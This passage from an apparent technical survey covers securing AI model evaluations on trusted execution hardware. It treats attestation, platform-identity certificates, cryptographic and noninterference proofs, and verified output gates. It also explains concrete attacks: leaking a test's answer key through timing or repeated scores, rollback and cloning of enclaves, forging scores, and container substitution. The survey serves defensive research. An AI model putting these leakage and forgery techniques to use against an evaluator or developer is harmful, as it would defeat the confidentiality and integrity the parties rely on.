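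A rival that owns the listed machine can try to steal the one key that can still forge evidence. Listing still has some value, because the other party knows which machine to inspect and guard.

The rival may also have stolen the key before the inspection. Sakurai suggests a factory reset when the machine enters service. The Ritual essay explains that a reset on Intel hardware creates a new platform identifier, so evidence forged under the old identifier no longer matches the current list. The two parties could therefore reset the machine together, record its new identifier and start guarding the machine immediately.

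### Proving who operates the machine

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai proposed in September 2026, replaces a fixed list with certificates from the organisation that runs the machines:

1. The organisation checks the vendor's certificate or evidence for a machine and extracts the chip's identifier.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier.
3. A client verifies the machine's attestation evidence as usual.
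4. The client checks that the identifier in the organisation's certificate matches the one in the evidence or the vendor's certificate.

An attacker could copy the organisation's certificate, which is public, but could not match it with evidence from another machine. This holds even if the attacker has stolen the other machine's attestation key, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to that machine's chip. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the vendor. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware.

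Intel has a similar mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsements, but only for its own processors. TEE Anchor also covers AMD and Arm, although Sakurai had to test Arm's design on an emulator.

Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. That is reasonable for a bank renting computers from a large cloud company, but not when the host is a rival. The certificate would then correctly show that the machine belongs to the rival, who could physically attack it. Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor can prevent relay attacks on attested TLS, but this assumes that the enclave's keys leak only through physical attacks and that the organisation keeps attackers away from the machine.

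The scheme would be more useful if both rivals had to install the machine together and then sign the certificate. Proof of Cloud, an alliance that keeps a shared register of where particular processors are, comes closer to this. Its members see machines in person and vote on additions to the register. Sakurai considers this a disadvantage compared with TEE Anchor, but rivals may prefer a procedure in which neither has to trust the other.

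A certificate or register entry describes the machine only at the time of the visit. An interposer attack may take only 15 minutes, so observers would need to watch the machine for the whole evaluation. Fabricked runs entirely in software, so observers would not see it, and the parties would also have to check the firmware version.

### Using hardware from two vendors

The parties could run the same evaluation on an Intel and an AMD machine and accept the score only if both agree. To fake a score, the host would have to defeat both. To steal the weights or questions, it would need to defeat only one, because both machines hold them:

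```
false score    ⇒  Broken(Intel machine)  ∧  Broken(AMD machine)
stolen secret  ⇐  Broken(Intel machine)  ∨  Broken(AMD machine)
```

The Ritual essay also notes that using more operators makes results easier to trust but secrets harder to keep. Splitting the secrets so that no machine has all of them would avoid this tradeoff, but the essay warns that computing on split data adds time and network traffic.

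Using two brands of processor also provides less independence than it seems to. Battering RAM works on both Intel and AMD servers, so a rival host that houses both machines can attack both. The machines may also round numbers differently, so the parties would have to agree on an allowed difference between the two scores, which gives a dishonest host some room to cheat.

Vendors in the same country also share the risk of a government order. The Ritual essay suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of their chips and that the US government could force them to hand over attestation keys. If so, a rival state would gain little from using chips from two American vendors. It could instead require matching scores from an American chip and one of its own. This would protect the score as long as either chip was sound, but the weights and questions would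 stay secret only if both were.

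## Cryptographic proofs about attested execution

In a symbolic model, a reveal rule gives the attacker an entire key. The model cannot represent an attacker who learns half of the key or has a small chance of guessing it. Computational proofs, the usual kind in cryptography, can represent both. In these proofs, messages are bit strings, the attacker is any algorithm that finishes in a feasible time, and the proof bounds the attacker's probability of success.

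### Games, probabilities and reductions

A computational definition of security is often a game. In the standard game for signatures, the attacker requests signatures on any messages it likes, and wins if it then produces a valid signature on a new message. A scheme is unforgeable if every feasible attacker has only a negligible chance of winning, meaning one that falls faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the keys get longer.

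Nobody can prove this outright for a practical scheme. Cryptographers instead give a reduction, which turns any successful attacker into a method for solving a problem they believe is hard, such as recovering x from g^x. They can also reduce the security of a protocol to the security of its parts. In outline, a proof about attestation might end with:

```
Pr[client accepts false evidence]
   ≤  Pr[attacker forges a MAC]  +  Pr[attacker forges a signature]
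```

Computational proofs can expose weaknesses that symbolic models rule out by assumption. In a symbolic model, two fresh random values are never equal. But a device's two-byte share of an SPDM session identifier has only 65,536 possible values. If the device picks them at random, there is about a 50% chance of a repeat within 300 sessions. A computational proof would include a term for such repeats, which here would be too large to ignore.

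Computational definitions of security also count partial leaks as breaks. Suppose an encryption scheme revealed the first bit of every message. A symbolic model would not capture this leak because it doesn't represent messages as bits. In the usual computational game, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and has to say which was encrypted. The attacker would win by choosing messages with different first bits.

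### Attested computation

*Foundations of Hardware-Based Attested Computation and Application to SGX* (Barbosa, Portela and colleagues, 2016) defines three tools, each built on the one before: attested computation, a key exchange for attestation, and secure outsourced computation. *Secure Multiparty Computation from SGX* (Portela, Barbosa and colleagues, 2017) restates the model and extends it to several parties.

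The model reduces an SGX machine to three commands. Init creates the machine's keys, Load puts a program into a new enclave, and Run gives the enclave an input and returns its output. Programs can have the hardware compute a MAC over their own code and a message. A special process, which represents Intel's quoting enclave, turns valid MACs into signatures. The attacker controls everything else on the machine.

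The inputs a client sends and the outputs it receives form a trace. The attacker wins the game if the client accepts a trace that no enclave running the approved program produced. The attacker can withhold later outputs, so the client's trace only has to match the beginning of the enclave's.

To achieve this, the enclave keeps a list of all its inputs and outputs and authenticates the whole list with each new output. Numbering the outputs would not be enough. Suppose the questions and answers are public and the model's answers are partly random:

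1. The host loads two copies of the evaluation program and sends the same questions to both.
2. The copies give different answers, each correctly numbered and signed.
3. For each question, the host forwards the better answer.

The evaluator would accept a set of answers that neither copy produced. When each signature covers the whole list, the second answer is valid only with the first answer from the same copy.

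Portela and colleagues prove that their extended version is secure if the MAC and signature schemes are unforgeable. They also prove, without assuming unforgeability, that the added code reveals nothing about the program's internal state beyond what the original program would reveal.

Attestation does not hide the trace, so the developer also needs a secret key shared with the enclave. *A Cryptographic Treatment of Software Guard Extensions* (Barbosa, Portela and colleagues, 2015) outlines the central theorem. The enclave runs a key exchange under attestation and passes the key to a second program, which runs without attestation. If the attestation scheme is secure and leaks nothing extra, the key exchange only has to withstand a passive attacker, and the resulting key is indistinguishable from a random string. The developer can then encrypt its weights with that key. The theorem doesn't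 cover attested TLS, which uses a different key exchange and ties the evidence to it differently.

### Several parties and one untrusted host

The 2017 protocol resembles an AI evaluation. Several parties send secret inputs to one enclave on a machine that none of them trusts, and the enclave returns their outputs.

Portela and colleagues compare the protocol with an imaginary trusted party that does the same computation. Their proof uses a simulator, an algorithm that receives only what the dishonest parties are allowed to learn and produces a fake run from it. In place of honest parties' messages, the simulator encrypts dummy data of the right length. If no feasible attacker can tell the fake run from a real one, the real run reveals nothing beyond what the dishonest parties are allowed to learn.

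The enclave's program contains public information about every party and completes a key exchange with each before it starts computing. This should stop the attack described earlier, in which each party gets its own copy of the enclave. Each party would complete its key exchange with only one copy, so neither copy would finish set-up.

The theorem holds for any deterministic function, provided the attestation, key exchange and encryption are secure and the parties accept that the lengths of inputs and outputs will leak. A model that samples its output would need a random seed, which the developer and evaluator could supply jointly as part of their inputs. The theorem also assumes that the attacker decides in advance which parties to corrupt, that everyone has the others' correct public keys, and that the processor cannot be corrupted. The attacker controls message delivery, so it can stop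 one party from receiving the score.

### An ideal processor that everyone shares

Portela and colleagues gave up one guarantee for efficiency: their proof does not ensure that the protocol stays secure alongside arbitrary other protocols. Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2017, demand this stronger property, known as universal composability. They replace the hardware with an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted machine that behaves exactly as specified:

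```
install(session, prog):  choose a random identifier eid
                         store prog with empty memory

resume(eid, input):      output, memory = prog(input, memory)
                         return output, sign(msk, <session, eid, prog, output>)
```

One manufacturer key, msk, signs for every processor, and anyone can obtain the matching public key. This models the anonymous group signatures in Intel's original SGX scheme. All users and all protocols share the key, just as buyers of real processors rely on one manufacturer. Pass and colleagues argue that modeling a new key for each protocol would make proofs easier but would not describe hardware that people reuse.

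### Why a public signature obstructs the proof

Suppose that only the developer has a processor, and a cryptographer wants to prove that the evaluator learns nothing beyond the score.

1. In a real run, the developer's processor signs a message and the evaluator receives it.
2. The simulator has to produce a similar message with a signature that passes the same check.
3. It cannot compute the signature, because the manufacturer's private key never leaves the processors.
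4. It cannot substitute a key pair of its own, because the evaluator can look up the manufacturer's real public key.
5. If the evaluator had a processor, the simulator could run the program there and obtain a genuine signature. Without one, the simulation fails.

This failure reflects a real gain for the evaluator, which now has a signature that it could not have made alone and can use to convince outsiders that somebody with a genuine processor took part. If both parties had processors and the signatures were anonymous, outsiders could not rule out that the evaluator had made the signature itself.

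Pass and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem through a related problem, which is that a simulator must also work out which input a dishonest party has chosen. If the party gives the input to its own processor, the simulator sees it on the way. A party without a processor might send only messages designed to hide the input. If the simulator could read the input from those messages, so could the honest recipient, who has a processor and is therefore more capable than the simulator, and the messages would fail to hide the input.

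Their main results on joint computation, for an attacker who chooses its victims in advance, are:

| Who has a processor | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties | Secure key exchange, anonymous signatures | Any two-party computation is possible |
| Not every party | No further shared set-up | General secure computation is impossible |
| Only a server | Secure key exchange, special reference string | Any multi-party computation is possible |
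| Both parties, with trusted clocks | Secure key exchange | Any two-party computation is possible, with fair delivery of results |
| One party, with a trusted clock | One-way functions exist | Fair delivery is impossible in general, even with the reference string |

The impossibility theorem in the second row does not describe an attack on the weights or the questions, and the 2017 protocol of Portela and colleagues shows that one processor is enough under a weaker definition of security. Under that definition, the parties lose the general guarantee about other protocols and the ability to deny taking part. Losing deniability may matter a great deal to two governments that want to keep an evaluation secret, but it may not matter to an evaluator who plans to publish a score, because readers need evidence that they can check.

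### What the provable protocols would require

In the protocol for two processors, each enclave receives the other party's encrypted input and computes the result itself. The evaluator's machine would therefore hold the developer's weights and would need to be powerful enough to run the model. Given the interposer attacks on current hardware, the developer may prefer a single machine that both parties guard, even though the theorem for that arrangement is weaker.

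The program in this protocol also contains a deliberate backdoor, which the simulator needs to make the enclave return the correct result without knowing the honest party's input. Anyone who runs the enclave can use the backdoor to make it sign any value as the output. Honest parties are safe because each reads the result from its own enclave. But a third party cannot rely on a signed evaluation score, since a developer could have its own enclave sign 91% when the true score was 62%.

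The protocol with one server has a different backdoor. It relies on a reference string set up by a trusted third party, who can issue an identity key to each participant. Honest participants never ask for theirs. If someone gives the enclave a participant's identity key, the enclave reveals the key that protects that participant's input. The simulator uses this to learn dishonest parties' inputs. In a real evaluation, the third party could compute everyone's identity keys and, together with the host, read both the weights and the questions. Pass and colleagues suggest that the hardware manufacturer could be this third party, but rival states might find that hard to accept.

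The defence against diversion attacks depends on evidence that identifies the machine, which conflicts with the requirement for anonymous signatures. Pass and colleagues say that their two-processor protocol would be insecure if it simply switched to signatures that identify the processor, but the one-server protocol adapts easily to such signatures.

Fair delivery would keep a developer from hiding a low score by aborting the run. In the protocol with two clocks, both enclaves compute the result but withhold it, initially for an exponentially long time. They then take turns sending acknowledgements, each of which halves the recipient's waiting time. If a dishonest party gets the result by round r and stops cooperating, the other party gets it by round 2r.

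### Weaker ideals for real hardware

In *AGATE* (2025), Martinico and Kohlweiss question whether any real processor can implement this ideal. They propose a modular version in which the analyst specifies the enclave's features, the attacks the host can carry out and the information in the attestation.

*Trusted Execution for Private and Secure Computation* (Martinico, 2025) gives a concrete reason for the change. Martinico and co-workers had used the ideal of Pass and colleagues to prove the security of Steel, a protocol for computing on encrypted data in the cloud. Steel becomes insecure if the host can return an enclave to an earlier state. The same problem affects another theorem of Pass and colleagues, under which an enclave can enforce a fixed limit on queries to secret data. A developer might rely on this limit to restrict how many questions an evaluator asks, but a host that rolled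 back the enclave would reset the count.

A trusted counter can help, but the order of operations is hard to get right. As Martinico explains, an enclave that saves its state before increasing the counter lets the host interrupt it and restore the previous state. An enclave that increases the counter first may be unable to recover from a crash between the two steps. A counter also does not stop a host from running clones of the enclave in parallel.

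Martinico and Kohlweiss describe another model, by Dörre, Mechler and Müller-Quade, in which the manufacturer has built in a backdoor that can make any enclave record and leak its data. In that model, the three researchers' protocol for comparing two private lists is secure only when both parties are honest.

Pass and colleagues used a version of the universal composability framework for shared resources. Martinico and Kohlweiss say this version left some components underspecified. A 2020 replacement is meant to fix this.

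### Tools between the two styles

Computational soundness research studies when a symbolic proof implies a computational one. Abadi and Rogaway proved the first well-known result, for encryption against an attacker who only listens. It requires, among other things, that no key encrypts itself, directly or through a cycle of other keys. Micciancio and Warinschi later extended the approach to attackers who alter messages. Each such theorem applies only to the operations it covers, so an analyst of attested TLS would need one that covers signatures, hashes, encryption and Diffie-Hellman exchange together. Pass and colleagues warn that ideal versions of encryption and signatures have proved flawed when researchers replaced them with real cryptography without such a justification.

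Analysts can instead use software to prove the computational claim. CryptoVerif, which Bruno Blanchet wrote after ProVerif, transforms one game into another in small steps, largely automatically, and calculates a bound on the attacker's probability of success. Researchers used it on a draft of TLS 1.3 in 2017. EasyCrypt users write the games as short probabilistic programs and guide the proof while the tool checks each step. EasyCrypt can handle more intricate arguments than CryptoVerif but takes more expert work. The Squirrel Prover uses a logic that resembles symbolic reasoning but has rules that are valid for computational attackers. A 2022 extension by Cremers, Fontaine and Jacomme covers attackers with quantum computers.

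*Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof that reduces the security of a basic attestation protocol to that of its signature scheme. The proof shows that an attacker cannot forge a statement about the server's state, but it does not cover a TLS connection or the secrecy of anything sent over one.

### Recent proofs for TLS and AI services

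*LURK-T* (2025) contains a computational analysis of TLS 1.3 with part of the server inside an enclave. A "crypto service" in the enclave performs the sensitive key operations, and a separate engine communicates with the client. One goal, "trusted key-binding", requires that the crypto service can compute the connection's keys and that the hardware attests to the matching handshake transcript. This is close to the goal of a binder in attested TLS. But the engine also has the keys, so a developer who sent weights over the connection would need evidence about the engine as well.

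An attested proxy between users and commercial language models is the subject of *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). The user's software releases a request only after checking evidence that covers the approved measurement, a fresh nonce and the connection's key. The secrecy game compares two requests whose permitted leakage is equal, much like the earlier secrecy goal for evaluations. The proof changes the game in four steps:

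1. Rule out forged attestation evidence.
2. Rule out incorrect execution inside the enclave.
3. Replace one secret request with the other inside the program.
4. Replace the encrypted request on the client's connection.

The first, second and fourth steps rely on assumptions about the hardware and cryptography. The third needs no cryptographic assumption, but it does assume that the proxy's program satisfies noninterference, meaning that changing the secret request changes nothing an observer can see beyond the permitted leakage. An evaluation protocol could reuse this argument only if someone had proved the corresponding property for the code that runs the model on the test data.

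## Noninterference proofs for code that handles weights and test data

The attested proxy's proof assumes noninterference, which attestation cannot establish. If an approved program contained a line that wrote the weights to the host's disk, the hardware would still sign accurate evidence about that program. A separate proof therefore has to show that the code does not leak the weights or test data.

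### Two runs that differ only in a secret

Noninterference compares two runs of a program P. Both runs have the same public inputs p, but one has the secret s and the other has s'. The program satisfies noninterference if an observer cannot tell the runs apart:

```
for all p, s, s':   obs(P(p, s)) = obs(P(p, s'))
```

Here obs stands for everything the observer can see. As with the protocol's secrecy goal, an evaluation needs a relaxed form, which requires the runs to look alike only when a stated result f is the same in both:

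```
f(p, s) = f(p, s')   ⇒   obs(P(p, s)) = obs(P(p, s'))
```

If f is the score, two models that both get 620 questions right must look identical from outside. When a model samples its answers at random, the analyst can treat the random seed as an input that both runs share.

A program can leak a secret without copying it. Suppose the program contains the instruction "if the answer to question 3 is B, write 1 to the host's memory". The host learns something about the answer from whether the 1 appears. A checker has to track these implicit flows as well as direct copies.

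The strength of the theorem depends on what the analyst includes in obs:

| What the observer sees | How it could leak a secret in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Contents of messages | An error report includes part of a question |
| Length of encrypted messages | The program sends a longer reply for a wrong answer |
| Timing | The program takes longer to process a right answer |
| Memory access patterns | The program reads a different table for each correct answer |

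The host can see all four, and a remote party can usually see the first three for its own connection.

### Proofs about enclave programs

Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues (2015) built *Moat*, a tool that checks the machine code of SGX enclaves. They model an attacker who can overwrite all memory outside the enclave after every instruction. They proved that this covers everything else their model's hostile operating system could do to the enclave, such as interrupting it or changing its page tables, provided that the hardware measured every page at launch. Moat flags each register and memory location whose contents depend on a secret, then uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether any run can write flagged data outside the enclave.

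One of their examples is an enclave that stores a secret for generating one-time passwords:

1. The enclave encrypts the secret with a key that only it can obtain.
2. It copies the ciphertext to the host's memory, so that the host can save it to disk.
3. It reads the number of bytes to copy from a variable that is also in the host's memory.
4. The attacker increases that number, and the enclave copies the key along with the ciphertext.

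The encryption and attestation worked correctly, so a protocol verifier would have found nothing wrong, but Moat rejects the program. The fix is to always copy exactly 64 bytes.

Even the corrected program fails strict noninterference, because the ciphertext depends on the secret. Sinha and colleagues solve this by combining Moat with ProVerif. Moat first proves that the key never leaves the enclave, and ProVerif uses that result to prove that the ciphertext is safe to release. The analyst then marks the ciphertext as "declassified", and Moat excludes it when comparing runs.

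That approach would be too weak for a score because Moat doesn't check what the program writes to a declassified location, so a program that wrote part of the weights there would pass. The relaxed condition above is stricter because it requires the program's entire output to be the same whenever the score is the same.

Moat could handle only a few hundred instructions. Sinha, Costa and colleagues (2016) handled larger programs in *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions* by restricting how the programs communicate. The application can perform any computation, but data can leave the enclave only through a small library that encrypts it. Their tool checks that the application never writes outside the enclave, never interferes with the library's memory and enters the library only at approved points. A compiler inserts run-time checks that make these properties easier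 to prove. The tool examines the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The tool proved all but 49 of roughly 24,000 required checks across six programs. Forty-five of the 49 timed out, and the other four were false alarms. Sinha and colleagues did not prove that the library's own sending function does not leak, and left that for future work.

This design assumes that everyone who can decrypt the output is entitled to it. That assumption can fail in an evaluation, where the recipient may be the other party. A malicious grading program could send the weights to the evaluator over the encrypted channel, and the tool would find no violation. The library used in an evaluation therefore has to enforce the release rule as well as encrypt the output.

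### Proofs about the platform

Proofs about a program assume that the platform isolates it. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) defines an idealized enclave platform and proves that its measurements identify programs correctly, that an attacker can influence an enclave only through its inputs, and that the attacker learns only what the threat model allows it to observe.

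They then showed that every operation in their models of SGX and of Sanctum, a processor design from MIT, corresponds to an operation on the ideal platform. For SGX, this holds only if the attacker cannot watch the processor's caches or the enclave's page tables, because SGX lets the operating system see which pages an enclave has used and the enclave shares a cache with other software. Sanctum gives each enclave its own part of the cache and keeps its page tables private, so its result does not need this assumption.

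*Cerberus* (2022) extends this ideal platform to enclaves that share read-only memory, which might let several evaluation programs use one copy of a model's weights. The proof covers a formal model of the platform, not the working prototype's code.

*Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) proves noninterference for actual code. Komodo replaces SGX's enclave instructions with a small software monitor written in Arm assembly. The attacker controls the operating system and one malicious enclave. The theorem allows the attacker to learn why another enclave stopped, what value it returned, and which memory pages it took or gave back. It does not cover what an enclave's own program reveals.

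An earlier, unverified version of the monitor had only about 950 lines but still contained critical bugs. While trying to prove the code correct, the team found one that let the operating system name the same page of memory for two different purposes. The bugs they later found by running the verified version were all in parts they had trusted or not fully specified. The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi, which cannot isolate the monitor's memory, so it offered no practical security. Microsoft's *Project Komodo* repository is now read-only, and its notes describe the project as unmaintained.

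In *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) verified an early prototype of Arm's firmware, including the Realm Management Monitor. Plain noninterference fails for this system because the hypervisor can reclaim a realm's memory without the realm's permission. The realm never reads altered data, but its next attempt to use that memory fails, so the hypervisor has still affected the realm.

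The team instead compared the firmware with an ideal system in which each realm has its own private memory and registers. Six rules define when data may cross a realm's boundary, for example when a realm passes values to the hypervisor in a request. The theorem is that the real system behaves like the ideal one. A reader needs only about 200 lines of specification to understand what it guarantees.

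The proof work also exposed bugs in the firmware. In one case, a C function left a secret in a processor register, and an assembly routine then wrote that register to memory. A checker that examined the C and the assembly separately would have missed this. VeriGu's public code repository, *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, contains the proofs and instructions for rechecking them.

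*Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing* (2023) proposes a monitor design that is not tied to one make of processor and a method for linking proofs about the design to proofs about the code. It presents only part of the formal model. Vafeiadi Bila (2024) reported in a talk for Arm that the company had verified the specification of its monitor with the HOL4 theorem prover. That result can show that the specified rules are sound, but not that a particular firmware release follows them.

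The main proofs compare as follows:

| Work | Property | Method | Size | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, 2015 | No secret leaves the enclave except in marked outputs | Automatic proof on machine code | 147 to 575 instructions | Side channels, cryptographic library, multithreading |
| Sinha and colleagues, 2016 | Data leaves only through the library | Automatic proof on machine code with run-time checks | Programs of 14 to 155 KB | Side channels, leaks in the library |
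| Subramanyan and colleagues | Correct measurement, integrity and confidentiality | Machine-checked proofs about models | About 4,800 lines of models, 4,300 of proof | Real implementations, physical attacks, multiple cores |
| Ferraiuolo and colleagues | Noninterference between an enclave and other software | Machine-checked proofs about assembly code | 2,710 lines of code, 18,655 of proof | Leaks by the enclave's program, most side channels, monitor and enclaves on multiple cores |
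| Li and colleagues | Firmware behaves like an ideal system | Proofs in the Coq proof assistant | About 4,300 lines of code, 20,600 of Coq | Side channels, physical attacks, start-up assembly code, cryptographic library |

### Constant-time code

Programmers can prevent many timing leaks by writing constant-time code, in which secrets never determine which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. The code also has to avoid instructions whose duration depends on their data. If a program compares a written answer with the correct one and stops at the first letter that differs, its running time reveals how many letters matched. A constant-time version compares every letter and combines the results at the end.

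An analyst can check such code by adding its branches and memory addresses to obs and then proving noninterference as before. Komodo's hash function came from earlier work, which included a proof that the function has no cache or timing leaks of this kind. Hash functions suit such proofs because they perform the same operations on every block of data.

Language models are much harder. A model produces its answer in short pieces of text called tokens, and the number of tokens depends on both the weights and the question. The program could hide the length by always generating the maximum number, but if answers averaged 200 tokens and the limit was 2,000, it would generate ten times as many tokens. Some models also send different tokens through different parts of the network, so their memory accesses depend on the text they are processing.

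### How much a score can leak

Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the developer receives the number of correct answers. The harness is the program that asks the questions and computes the score. Its permitted leakage has a simple upper limit:

```
answer key:   1,000 × log2(4)    =  2,000 bits
one score:    log2(1,001)        ≈  9.97 bits
fifty scores: 50 × log2(1,001)   ≈  498 bits, a quarter of the key
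```

The actual leak is usually smaller. If the key is random and a model always answers A, its score will nearly always be close to 250, so it carries only about 6 bits. But the developer can choose its models to extract particular answers. It could submit one model, then submit it again with the answer to question 1 changed from A to B. If the score goes up by one, the correct answer is B. If it goes down by one, the correct answer is A, and if it stays the same, the correct answer is C or D.

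Each of these runs can satisfy the relaxed form of noninterference, because that form allows the score to depend on the key. The parties have to limit this leak by capping the number of runs.

Timing could reveal far more. Suppose the harness sends an encrypted progress message after each question and takes a millisecond longer when the answer is right. A developer who can time the messages needs only three runs:

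1. The developer submits a model that always answers A. The slow messages identify every question whose answer is A.
2. A model that always answers B identifies the questions whose answer is B.
3. A model that always answers C identifies the questions whose answer is C, and the answer to every remaining question is D.

The developer now has all 2,000 bits, although three scores could have carried at most 30. The same attack works if the messages for right and wrong answers differ in length.

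A malicious program could still leak information after the progress messages are removed. If a run can end at any millisecond within an hour, the program could choose among 3.6 million end times and so send almost 22 bits, more than twice as much as the score carries. If the reply can be any length up to a million bytes, its length could carry another 20 bits.

All of these harnesses could pass a proof in which obs includes only message contents. If obs also includes time, two runs expose the first leak. In one run, the answer to question 1 is A and the answer to question 2 is B. In the other, the answers are swapped. A model that always answers A gets the same score both times, but the slow message comes after a different question. The proof fails because the runs look different although the permitted result is the same.

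The harness could pass by sending one reply of fixed length at a time the parties chose before the run. The proof would also have to cover errors. If a run can miss its deadline, the observer learns whether it did, so the parties must either count this as permitted leakage or show that missing the deadline does not depend on a secret.

### GPU kernels and drivers

Existing proofs cover far less code than an AI evaluation uses. A typical evaluation in a confidential virtual machine depends on millions of lines of code in the Linux kernel, GPU driver, mathematical libraries and inference software. Komodo needed about seven lines of proof for each line of implementation, and the Arm firmware about five. At those rates, a million lines of code would need at least five million lines of proof.

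Much of NVIDIA's software is also closed. Even with the source code, a team would need a formal model of the GPU, including the instructions used by its kernels, the small programs that do the AI model's arithmetic. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, whereas Moat and the idealized platform assume a single thread, and Komodo runs its monitor and enclaves on a single core. The Arm proof handles several cores running concurrently, but it required new techniques for just a few thousand lines of firmware.

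AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could greatly reduce the labour of writing these proofs. Ferraiuolo and colleagues spent about two person-years on Komodo, and minor changes sometimes broke proofs in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. A proof assistant checks every step, so the parties would not have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. They could rerun the check themselves, which takes four core-hours for Komodo.

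If AI systems wrote the proofs, people would still have to read the theorem statement and the assumptions about the machine. An AI system asked to prove that a harness does not leak secrets could produce a correct proof that assumes the observer cannot measure time, which would not rule out timing leaks. AI-written proofs also would not give outsiders access to closed code or show that a model of the GPU matches the real chip.

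### Verifying a narrow output gate

For now, a more practical choice is to leave most of the software unverified and force all output through a small verified program. This builds on the 2016 library. For the multiple-choice test, it could work as follows:

1. The inference software receives the weights and the questions, but not the answer key.
2. It passes its 1,000 choices to the gate, a separate program that holds the key.
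3. The gate counts the correct choices in constant time.
4. The gate checks the run's label and the number of earlier runs, then sends a fixed-length score at the agreed time.

The answer key never enters the inference software, so bugs there cannot leak it directly. The gate might need only a few hundred lines of its own code, well within the size that researchers have already verified.

This depends on the inference software having no way to send data out except through the gate. In a confidential virtual machine, the operating system can write to memory it shares with the host, and a gate running as an ordinary program on that operating system could not stop those writes. The gate would have to run in its own enclave or in a more privileged layer of the virtual machine, and a verified monitor would have to block every other route.

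The GPU makes this harder because a faulty or malicious driver could write the weights in plaintext to the unprotected buffers it shares with the GPU. The driver therefore stays in the trusted computing base under this arrangement. With the trusted I/O designs, the monitor might be able to forbid those buffers.

A gate counts correctly but cannot establish that the score is right, because the unverified software might have taken the choices from a different model or a stored list. The parties still have to inspect that software.

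A gate also cannot stop a program from hiding information in a permitted score. If an evaluator's own code runs beside the model, the evaluator could include the correct answers in that code and so choose the exact score. Fifty scores would still reveal very little of the weights.

Leaking even a few bits can do serious damage. If the host has an encrypted copy of the weights, 26 scores could carry the 256-bit key needed to decrypt it. The enclave should therefore erase the decryption key before any of the evaluator's code runs, and the developer should encrypt the weights under a new key for each evaluation.

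The gate also does not hide the inference software's activity from the host, which may be able to measure how long the GPU works on each question or how much power it draws. The gate suits only tests that a program can grade. If people grade the answers, as in the Google pilot, a single 2,000-character answer, at 8 bits per character, could carry up to 16,000 bits, about 32 times as much as all fifty scores combined.

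## What protocol proofs missed in deployed systems

Existing noninterference proofs cover only small programs, so most code in today's attested systems has been tested and reviewed but not formally verified. Protocol proofs do not verify this code but assume that the client makes every check in the model, that the measurement identifies the software, that random numbers are unpredictable and that the firmware follows its specification. Advisories and audits from the past few years report at least one failure of each assumption.

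### A check that the client skipped

In the version of Cocos AI that attested during the handshake, the enclave hashed its public key together with the client's nonce and put the result in the "report data" field of its evidence. The client was supposed to compute the same hash and compare. In a symbolic model, that comparison is part of the message the client can receive:

```
[ In(sign(<hash(pubEK, n), m>, ak)), ... ]  --[ Accepted(...) ]->  [ ]
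```

This rule applies only to evidence containing the expected hash, so the model cannot represent a client that reads the evidence but doesn't check the hash. A real client performs its checks one after another, and a programmer can leave one out.

Sardar and colleagues record that Cocos AI published two advisories about such code on August 16, 2026. On AMD machines, the client could accept evidence whose report data was nil, empty or missing. On Intel machines, the client was vulnerable to "session misbinding", which generally means that one end attributes a session to the wrong partner. Both flaws scored 9.1 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the relay attack on the same product.

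In Cocos AI, the report data links the evidence to the client's nonce and the enclave's key. If the client ignores the report data, an attacker who has any acceptable evidence about the approved program can pair it with their own key, without stealing the enclave's. On AMD, the host might get this evidence without the enclave's help, because newer firmware lets a host request a report with zeros in place of the guest's data. A client that treated the zeros as an empty field and ignored the value marking the report as the host's would accept it, and the developer's weights would then go to the host.

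In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI engineers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina had already warned of the danger. Their client turned off the standard certificate check, because enclaves often signed their own certificates, and relied on a custom function instead. They wrote that any bug in that function would leave the connection completely unverified, although a private certificate authority could provide partial protection. They also planned to formally analyze any new binder, but that would probably have missed both bugs, because the binder was sound in this respect and the client failed to enforce it. Separate code checked AMD and Intel evidence, whereas Sardar and colleagues deliberately model all hardware as one abstract platform.

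### A policy that admitted the wrong software

Contrast runs containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need, inside a confidential virtual machine. The host asks the virtual machine to start each container, so software inside the machine has to check every request against a policy. According to Edgeless Systems, its tool writes the policy by reading the customer's deployment files, downloading every layer of each container image, computing checksums and listing the commands and parameters that the host may use.

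On August 24, 2026, Edgeless Systems published an advisory that these policies did not detect every image substitution. Sardar and colleagues list the flaw's severity as between 9 and 10. It may be related to a flaw in Kata Containers, the open-source project whose policy system Contrast uses. On August 20, Huber (2026) announced in *CVE-2026-77176* that Kata's policy generator did not properly restrict storage and mounts when the host created a container, so a malicious host could place a container's files over sensitive locations or supply its own content. OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists another high-severity flaw that reached Contrast from Kata in April.

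In an evaluation, a host that could substitute an image might replace the grading program with one that always reports 91%. The attestation evidence would still show the approved virtual machine, the client's nonce and the right key. The earlier agreement property would also hold in a symbolic model, because the model treats the measurement m as a label for one fixed program. In the real system, m would identify a virtual machine that could run several programs.

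An evaluation would be safer if all its software were built into the image that the hardware measures at launch, because any substitution would then change m. The parties would have to approve a new measurement after every change, but an evaluation does not need the flexibility that a cloud service does.

### Random numbers that were too often zero

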